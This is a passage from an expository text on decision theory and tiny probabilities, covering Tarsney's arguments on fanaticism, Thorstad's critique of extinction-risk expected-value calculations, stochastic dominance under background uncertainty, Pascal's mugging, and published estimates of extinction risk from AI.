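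Someone who uses quantile discounting takes every step of the cycle. With the same threshold, someone who uses tail discounting takes the first step but refuses the second, because two bad states together are too probable to ignore. Tail discounting avoids the cycle by counting some of the small differences that quantile discounting ignores.

Tarsney thinks an opponent of fanaticism could most easily escape the theorem by accepting circular preferences. Someone with a threshold of one in 10¹⁵ need not have a preference cycle shorter than 10¹⁵ steps, so nobody could exploit them in practice. Tarsney still regards circular preferences as a serious drawback, and the theorem's assumptions are much weaker than those behind the arguments for fanaticism.

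### A range of permissible attitudes

Tarsney concludes that rationality forbids two extremes and permits a range of attitudes between them. It forbids fanaticism because of the money pump with two coins. It also forbids always preferring some sure improvement to a small enough change in probability, because that leads to the cycle. Between these extremes, a person may maximize the expectation of any bounded utility function that rises with value. Their preferences may also be incomplete, leaving some pairs of options unranked.

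Tarsney shows how someone with such gaps could respond to the original version of the cycle. At first, the person prefers the starting position to the final one, which is worse in every state, but has no other preferences among the options. Each time they take a step, they come to prefer the new position to the old one. With 10,000 states, they can take 9,999 steps. They must then refuse the last one, because it would leave them worse off than at the start, and they now regard their current position as at least as good as the start. They can therefore behave for a very long time much like someone who ignores small probabilities, without suffering a sure loss.

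In later work, Tarsney treats preferences as intentions about future choices and requires people not to plan a course of action that another available one dominates. A person may maximize expected value in one choice after another, but can't intend to do so in every possible situation. In the two-coin case, they can't plan to give up the larger blue ticket's prize whatever it turns out to be, but they needn't decide in advance which prizes they would keep.

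This constrains near-fanatics less than it constrains their opponents. A rational person can rank any finite list of options exactly as expected value does, but cannot rank the options in the cycle, which is also a finite list, as quantile discounting does.

Tarsney acknowledges that the position has several drawbacks. It requires giving up Anteriority, the principle about each possible person's chances. People who find completeness compelling will object to the gaps in preferences. Many people feel that it would be irrational to give up a very good future for a one-in-10¹⁰⁰ chance of a better one. Tarsney's view doesn't always rule out that choice, because a bounded utility function can have an extremely high upper bound.

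The view may also permit too much to be a useful guide. Under it, two philanthropists with the same evidence and the same view of what is valuable could disagree about whether to save 1,000 people for certain or take a one-in-a-billion chance of saving 10¹⁵, and neither would be mistaken.

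## Expected-value arguments about human extinction

Donors and philosophers most often meet extreme long shots in arguments about human extinction. In 2013 Bostrom considered a future in which a billion people live on Earth at any one time for another billion years. That amounts to 10¹⁸ years of life, or 10¹⁶ lives of a century each. He inferred that lowering the risk of an existential catastrophe by "a mere one-millionth of one percentage point" is worth at least a hundred times as much as a million lives. One-millionth of a percentage point is 10⁻⁸, and 10⁻⁸ × 10¹⁶ is 10⁸. Bostrom called the scenario conservative because it leaves out space settlement and digital minds. With those, he put the possible total at 10⁵² lives. (An existential catastrophe either ends humanity or permanently ruins its prospects, but the calculations below cover only extinction.)

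### Four lives for a dollar

Bostrom's figure gives the worth of a reduction in risk but not its cost. Tarsney adds a cost, mostly using cautious estimates. In a 2023 study, Karger and colleagues questioned 80 experts on catastrophic risks and 89 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions. The median expert gave human extinction by 2100 a probability of 6%, and the median superforecaster gave it 1%. Tarsney takes the 1% and assumes that biotechnology accounts for a tenth of it. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie estimated that spending $250 billion on biosecurity would cut the risk from biotechnology by at least a hundredth of its level. If every dollar achieves as much as the last, one dollar lowers the probability of extinction by

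0.01 × 0.1 × 0.01 / (2.5 × 10¹¹) = 4 × 10⁻¹⁷.

If ten billion people live in each century for the next billion years, there will be 10¹⁷ future lives. A dollar spent on biosecurity then saves 4 lives in expectation if it lowers the probability of extinction by 4 in 10¹⁷. The best charities GiveWell has found save a life for about $3,500, so by this calculation biosecurity does 14,000 times as much good per dollar.

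Estimates of how much the money would reduce the risk are largely guesswork. Benjamin Todd estimated that $100 billion could lower the total risk by a full percentage point, which makes a dollar 2,500 times as effective as in Tarsney's calculation. But the size of the future matters even more. If each dollar lowers the risk by 4 × 10⁻¹⁷, as in Tarsney's calculation, biosecurity spending does as much good per dollar as GiveWell's charities when surviving this century leads to an expected 7 trillion or so lives, or roughly 71,000 years at ten billion lives a century. To show that biosecurity does less good, a critic who accepts the other figures would therefore have to show that the estimate of 10¹⁷ lives is more than 10,000 times too high.

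### Risk that continues after this century

Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, argues that such estimates leave out the risk in later centuries. For humanity to have even a 10⁻⁸ chance of lasting another ten million centuries, the risk in each century must average less than about two in a million. Many people who worry about extinction put this century's risk at 15–20%, roughly 100,000 times higher. So the reduction Bostrom describes as minute could require an enormous fall in risk in every century to come. This objection depends on the risk staying high, because if later centuries were safe, removing 10⁻⁸ of risk from this one would be enough.

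Another paper by Thorstad, *High risk, low reward*, works out what follows if the risk never changes. Suppose that each century of human life has value v and carries the same risk r of extinction. The expected value of the future is

v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r.

At a risk of 20%, this is worth only four centuries. At 0.1%, it is worth 999.

Now suppose that someone cuts this century's risk by a fraction f. This removes a probability of f × r, and surviving the century is worth v/r, counting the century itself. The gain is therefore

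f × r × v/r = f × v.

Halving this century's extinction risk is worth half a century whether the risk starts at 20% or at 2%, because a more dangerous world has more risk to remove but a shorter expected future to save. Even eliminating this century's risk would be worth only one century. With ten billion lives a century and Tarsney's other assumptions, biosecurity then costs about $25,000 per life saved, seven times as much as GiveWell's best charities.

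In this model, a high estimate of extinction risk is not a reason to prioritize preventing extinction, although people usually treat it as one. If a project lowers the risk by a fixed number of percentage points instead of a fixed fraction, a higher risk makes the project less valuable.

The result holds under some changes to the model. If the value of a century grows in proportion to the number of centuries survived, a 10% cut in a risk of 20% is worth half of the present century. If value grows with the square of that number, the cut is worth 4.5 centuries. These figures become enormous only if the risk is much lower. At 0.02%, they are 500 centuries and 5 million centuries. Lowering the risk in every future century doesn't help much either, since a 90% cut in a permanent 20% risk is worth only 45 centuries.

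Thorstad also recalculates the results of Millett and Snyder-Beattie, who assumed a future of a million years and ignored other causes of extinction. The table shows the cost per year of life gained under two of their estimates of biological risk. For comparison, GiveWell's charities spend about $100 per year of life gained.

| Assumptions about other risks and later centuries | Biological risk of 2% a century | Biological risk of 0.005% a century |
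|---|---|---|
| No other risks | $0.125 | $50 |
| Total risk of 20% a century | $50 | $20,000 |
| Total risk of 20%, and the spending helps only this century | $250 | $100,000 |

Allowing for other risks raises the cost 400-fold, and counting only this century's benefits raises it another fivefold. The size of the biological risk matters just as much, since Millett and Snyder-Beattie used several methods to estimate it and got results that differed by a factor of thousands.

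The population may also fall without any catastrophe. Tarsney, citing the economists Dean Spears and Michael Geruso, notes that a long-lived humanity may stay far smaller than its resources could support. Suppose the present generation has 4 billion births and each later generation is 80% as large as the one before. Only 16 billion more people will ever live, and at Tarsney's figure of 4 × 10⁻¹⁷ per dollar, biosecurity costs $1.6 million for each of those lives. But this scenario requires birth rates to stay low forever, and nobody can be nearly certain that they will.

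### The time of perils

The main reply to Thorstad is that the risk will not stay high, a view he calls the time of perils hypothesis. The astronomer Carl Sagan suggested that a civilization enters a dangerous period when it acquires the power to destroy itself and becomes much safer if it learns to control that power. Settlements on other planets might also protect humanity from disasters that strike only one planet.

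*High risk, low reward* gives a formula for the value of the future under this hypothesis. The table shows the resulting value of a 10% cut in this century's risk, from 20% to 18%, as a multiple of the value of one century.

| Length of the dangerous period | Later risk of 0.1% a century | Later risk of one in a million a century |
|---|---|---|
| 2 centuries | 16 | 16,000 |
| 10 centuries | 2.8 | 2,700 |
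| 50 centuries | 0.10 | 0.46 |

If the danger never passed, the cut would be worth 0.1. If the danger lasted fifty centuries, with a 20% risk per century, humanity would almost certainly be extinct before it ended, so the safety that followed would add very little. The hypothesis therefore makes the cut much more valuable only if the danger passes soon and the risk then becomes very low.

Leopold Aschenbrenner offers an economic argument for the hypothesis. In his model, poorer societies accept some risk of extinction in return for faster growth, and richer ones spend more on safety, so the risk rises and then falls. According to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of Thorstad's paper, Thorstad considers this the best argument available but objects that the model ties risk to consumption. He thinks new technology is a more plausible source of the worst risks, and that more spending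 on safety may not be enough to contain them.

These reasons for doubting the time of perils don't justify near-certainty that it is false. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, quotes Beckstead's view that it would be overconfident to give humanity either a very high or a very low probability of surviving for a billion years. It also notes that the economist Nicholas Stern used an annual extinction risk of 0.1%, which Yew-Kwang Ng thought at least ten times too high. A risk of 0.1% gives humanity an expected 1,000 years, and a risk ten times lower gives it 10,000. Someone who finds these two risks equally credible should expect the average, 5,500 years.

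### A small credence in an enormous future

Tarsney gives a similar reply to all these objections, arguing that a vast future may supply most of the expected value even if it is unlikely. To Tarsney, a probability below 0.1% for the time of perils would seem overconfident. The table combines this reply with Thorstad's model, keeping the effect of a dollar at 4 × 10⁻¹⁷.

| Belief about the future after this century | Expected lives | Cost per life |
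|---|---|---|
| Ten billion lives a century for a billion years | 10¹⁷ | $0.25 |
| The same population, with a 1% risk of extinction every century | 10¹² | $25,000 |
| A 0.1% chance that the first row is right, and otherwise the second | 10¹⁴ | $250 |
| A 10⁻¹⁸ chance of 10⁵² lives, and otherwise the second | 10³⁴ | Less than 10⁻¹⁷ dollars |

In the third row, a donor who is 99.9% sure that Thorstad's model is right still finds biosecurity fourteen times as good as GiveWell's charities. This is a strong reply because one chance in a thousand is not extraordinarily small, and people can look for evidence about that chance by studying how past societies dealt with new dangers.

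The last row adapts Tarsney's example of a one-in-a-billion-billion chance of the future that Bostrom described. It implies that one dollar saves more lives in expectation than the whole Earth-bound future would contain. A donor who accepts the other figures would need to give 10⁵² lives a probability below about 10⁻³⁹ to prefer GiveWell's charities. The donor's preference therefore depends on whether the probability is 10⁻¹⁸ or 10⁻⁴⁰, and nobody has evidence that could distinguish the two. The calculation raises the stake by 35 orders of magnitude without any account of how fast the probability should fall as the stake grows.

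Tarsney recognizes that extreme estimates of the stakes often come from oversimplified models, and that more realistic models usually lower these estimates. But the few optimistic possibilities that remain can still determine the mean, as in the earlier examples of uncertainty across orders of magnitude.

A future of 10⁵² lives would also change the value of the safe bet, bednets. A child saved by a bednet may grow up to make extinction slightly more or less likely, and with so many future lives at stake, that effect outweighs the value of the child's own life. The value of each project then depends almost entirely on how much it changes the probability of the same future, so the size of that future cancels out when the projects are compared. Biosecurity probably changes the probability more because it is aimed at reducing extinction risk, but the support for this comes from facts about biosecurity,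 and a larger number of future lives doesn't strengthen it.

### Dominance when the background is uncertain

Tarsney argues that even someone who rejects expected-value maximization often can't ignore these calculations, because a donor is also uncertain about the value of things the donation doesn't affect, such as the lives of past people and animals. This background uncertainty can make the option with the higher expected value stochastically dominant. The argument assumes that the value of the world is the sum of the value in every life.

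A large prize can lift the total above a given level from much further below than one sure extra life can, as in Wilkinson's Indology argument. In the table, the background is equally likely to be positive or negative. Its interquartile range (the distance from the 25th to the 75th percentile) is 1,000 lives, and values become half as likely with every 500 lives further from the middle. The last three columns show how many percentage points each option adds to the chance of reaching each level.

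| Level of total value | Chance with neither option | One life for certain | 1% chance of 10,000 lives | 0.05% chance of 10 million lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2,000 | 96.9% | 0.004 | 0.031 | 0.002 |
| −1,000 | 87.5% | 0.017 | 0.125 | 0.006 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.069 | 0.500 | 0.025 |
| 1,000 | 12.5% | 0.017 | 0.875 | 0.044 |
| 2,000 | 3.1% | 0.004 | 0.969 | 0.048 |

Without the background, neither long shot would stochastically dominate the sure life. With it, the 1% chance of 10,000 lives gives a better chance of reaching every level of value, including those not in the table. Anyone who respects stochastic dominance must therefore choose it over the sure life, even with a bounded utility function. The 0.05% chance of 10 million lives has fifty times the expected value of the other long shot, but it increases the chance of reaching levels at zero and below by less than the sure life does,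 so people can refuse it without violating stochastic dominance.

Let s be the sure gain, p the long shot's chance of success and D the interquartile range of the background. If the prize is much larger than D, the long shot dominates when, approximately,

p > s/D.

When the level is set at the median of the background in the table, the sure gain adds about 0.7 × s/D to the chance of reaching it. The long shot adds p/2, because the background is below its median half of the time. More exactly, p must exceed about 1.4 × s/D, or 0.14% in this example, for the long shot to add more than the sure gain. This threshold doesn't depend on the size of the prize, so a mugger can't meet it by promising a larger one.

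The background must also have tails at least about as heavy as those in the example. With a normal distribution, almost all the worlds below a very low level are only just below it. One extra life would lift nearly all of them above that level, while the long shot would lift only a fraction p of them. Tarsney proves that the option with the higher expected value will dominate if the tails are heavy enough and the background is wide enough. But for any particular background, that option stops dominating once its advantage depends on small enough probabilities.

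In a related result from economics, *Background Risk and Small-Stakes Risk Aversion* (Mu, Pomatto and colleagues, 2023) shows that under plausible levels of background risk, no theory of choice can have people avoid small risks, respect stochastic dominance and take the background risk into account at the same time. Someone who turns down small favourable bets could still respect dominance by considering each bet in isolation. A donor could consider a donation in isolation too, but would then be judging it by the difference it makes and not by how well the world goes.

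#### A donation of $3,500

Tarsney applies the condition to a donor who can save one life for $3,500 or spend the money on reducing the risk of extinction. The required probability is then 1/D. Counting only humans, uncertainty about the past is at least billions of lives. Other vertebrates have been far more numerous, estimates of their numbers vary by orders of magnitude, and nobody knows whether their lives were good on balance. If an average vertebrate counts for at least one ten-thousandth as much as a human, Tarsney thinks 10¹⁴ lives is a safe lower bound for D, which makes the required probability 10⁻¹⁴ or less.

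Preventing extinction this century doesn't guarantee a vast future. Tarsney thinks it would be too pessimistic to give humanity less than a 1% chance of realizing most of its potential if it survives, so the last column shows the chance of preventing extinction multiplied by 1%.

| Estimate of what the money achieves | Chance that $3,500 prevents extinction | Chance that it brings about a vast future |
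|---|---|---|
| The biosecurity calculation | 1.4 × 10⁻¹³ | 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
| Todd's estimate | 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 3.5 × 10⁻¹² |
| A 1% chance that Todd is right, and otherwise the biosecurity calculation | 3.6 × 10⁻¹² | 3.6 × 10⁻¹⁴ |

The result of the biosecurity calculation is below the 10⁻¹⁴ threshold, but the results in the other two rows are above it. Tarsney therefore considers it very likely that reducing the risk of extinction dominates. A larger budget wouldn't change this, because it would increase the sure gain and the long shot's chance of success by the same proportion.

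The conclusion depends heavily on the background. For a donor who counts only human lives, D may be nearer 10⁹. The threshold is then 10⁻⁹, far above every figure in the last column, so dominance does not determine the choice unless the donor is just as uncertain about something else, such as life on other planets.

Another difficulty is that survival could lead to a terrible future. Suppose a vast future is a thousand times more likely to contain 10¹⁷ good lives than to be equally bad. The bad possibility hardly changes the expected value, but it raises the chance that total value falls below −5 × 10¹⁶. The good possibility offsets this only if the background is already below that level. With D at 10¹⁴, the chance of that is only about one in 3,000, even if the background's tails are as heavy as those with a = 1 in the earlier discussion of truncation. The long shot then makes a very bad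 total more likely, so it no longer dominates. It could dominate again if the background's uncertainty were about as large as the stakes.

The calculation also assumes that the project's success is independent of the background. If the project is more likely to succeed in worlds that are already good, it adds less at low levels of value, and p must be higher for it to dominate. An option can dominate only if it has the higher expected value, so a donor has to resolve Thorstad's objections before relying on the result.

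Tarsney accepts that in more extreme cases, dominance no longer requires people to maximize expected value. Anyone might be an asymptomatic carrier of a new pathogen that could wipe out humanity. If 10⁵² lives are at stake, maximizing expected value might require people to avoid restaurants and concerts and to wear full protective equipment at work. But the chance that these precautions would prevent extinction is so small compared with the sacrifice that dominance probably doesn't require them, however many future lives there may be.

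### When the comparison with Pascal's mugging is fair

Critics sometimes dismiss all arguments about extinction as Pascal's muggings. The label runs together several probabilities of very different sizes.

| Event | Probability |
|---|---|
| Extinction this century | 1% (median superforecaster) to 6% (median expert) |
| A $250 billion biosecurity programme prevents it | 1 in 100,000 |
| A $3,500 donation to the programme prevents it | 1 in 7 trillion |
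| The future contains 10⁵² lives | Unknown |

The mugger's victim thinks the story is almost certainly false, whereas many informed people take the danger of extinction seriously. The donor's chance of preventing extinction is tiny mainly because $3,500 is a small part of $250 billion. Yudkowsky argues that in any large effort that must either succeed or fail, each extra dollar adds only a minute amount to the probability of success, and that this doesn't make the effort a case of Pascal's wager.

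*Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* points out that people routinely prevent or insure against one-in-a-million risks, including in public safety. It contrasts these with a 10⁻²⁰ chance of a benefit of 10⁴⁰, where suspicion is reasonable. But acting on one-in-a-million risks doesn't show that people should act on a one-in-7-trillion chance of making a difference. To justify acting on the smaller chance, a donor has to think of the donation as part of the larger programme, as Kosonen suggests, or give weight to small differences in probability.

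If only the 8 billion people alive today count, the biosecurity programme would cost about $3 million per life saved, or about $80,000 per year of life, since the average person has around 40 years left. Many governments value a year of life at tens of thousands of dollars, so a rich country might come close to justifying the programme without counting future generations. A donor who could save a life elsewhere for $3,500 would need to count them. With Todd's estimate, however, the cost falls to $1,250 per life, and reducing the risk of extinction is the better choice for that donor even if only people alive today count.

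The label fits best when the case for a project depends on a future as large as 10⁵² lives and its supporters answer every doubt about the probability by pointing to the size of the stakes. The biosecurity calculation requires neither if the chance of a long Earth-bound future is at least one in a thousand.

### Probabilities of extinction from AI

One recent expected-value argument about AI counts only people now alive. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) explains why he agreed to advise a new institute for mathematical research on AI safety. He writes that if mathematicians can lower the probability that AI will cause human extinction by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved is over eight million. That figure is 0.1% of the current world population.

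A one-in-a-thousand chance of preventing extinction is far larger than the probabilities in Pascal's mugging. But that figure is a supposition, and Gowers doesn't claim to know how much mathematicians can achieve. Jacob Tsimerman, who founded the institute, admits that an international treaty would probably do far more. If the institute reduced the risk of extinction by only one in a billion, the same calculation would give eight expected lives saved, and the institute would have to compete with bednets on cost per life saved.

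Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that governments should use such probabilities. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay they republished in 2026, they consider how a forecaster could justify an estimate to a sceptic. Insurers estimate the risk of a car accident from records of similar drivers, but no past event is similar enough to extinction from AI. Astronomers can calculate the risk from asteroids because they understand the physics, but no comparable theory of AI exists. That leaves personal judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor consider too weak a basis for imposing burdensome restrictions on people who can reasonably disagree.

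They make an exception for companies and other private decision-makers, who may find the forecasts useful, so a donor can act on a guess that would not justify a law. But their argument doesn't show that the risk is small, and a government that does nothing is also relying on a judgement about it. It would be more cautious to look for policies that seem worthwhile across the range of credible estimates.

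Estimates of the risk of an AI catastrophe vary widely. In a *Financial Times* column in September 2026, the economist Tim Harford quotes Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, who puts the chance that AI will kill everyone within a decade above 10%. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, calls 10% "not unreasonable" but says that nobody knows how to make a sensible estimate. Harford also reports forecasts made by AI systems for a project called the Automatic AI Risks Outlook. They put the chance that AI will kill about a billion people at less than 0.5% by 2030 and less than 5% by 2050, and the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2050 at 8.5%.

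The project also forecasts smaller disasters, such as the loss of a thousand lives or a billion pounds. Harford sees this as an advantage because people can check those forecasts and may learn something about the larger risks. But a good record on small disasters would be only indirect evidence about extinction, and it would not show how much any particular policy or donation lowers the risk, a number Gowers had to assume.
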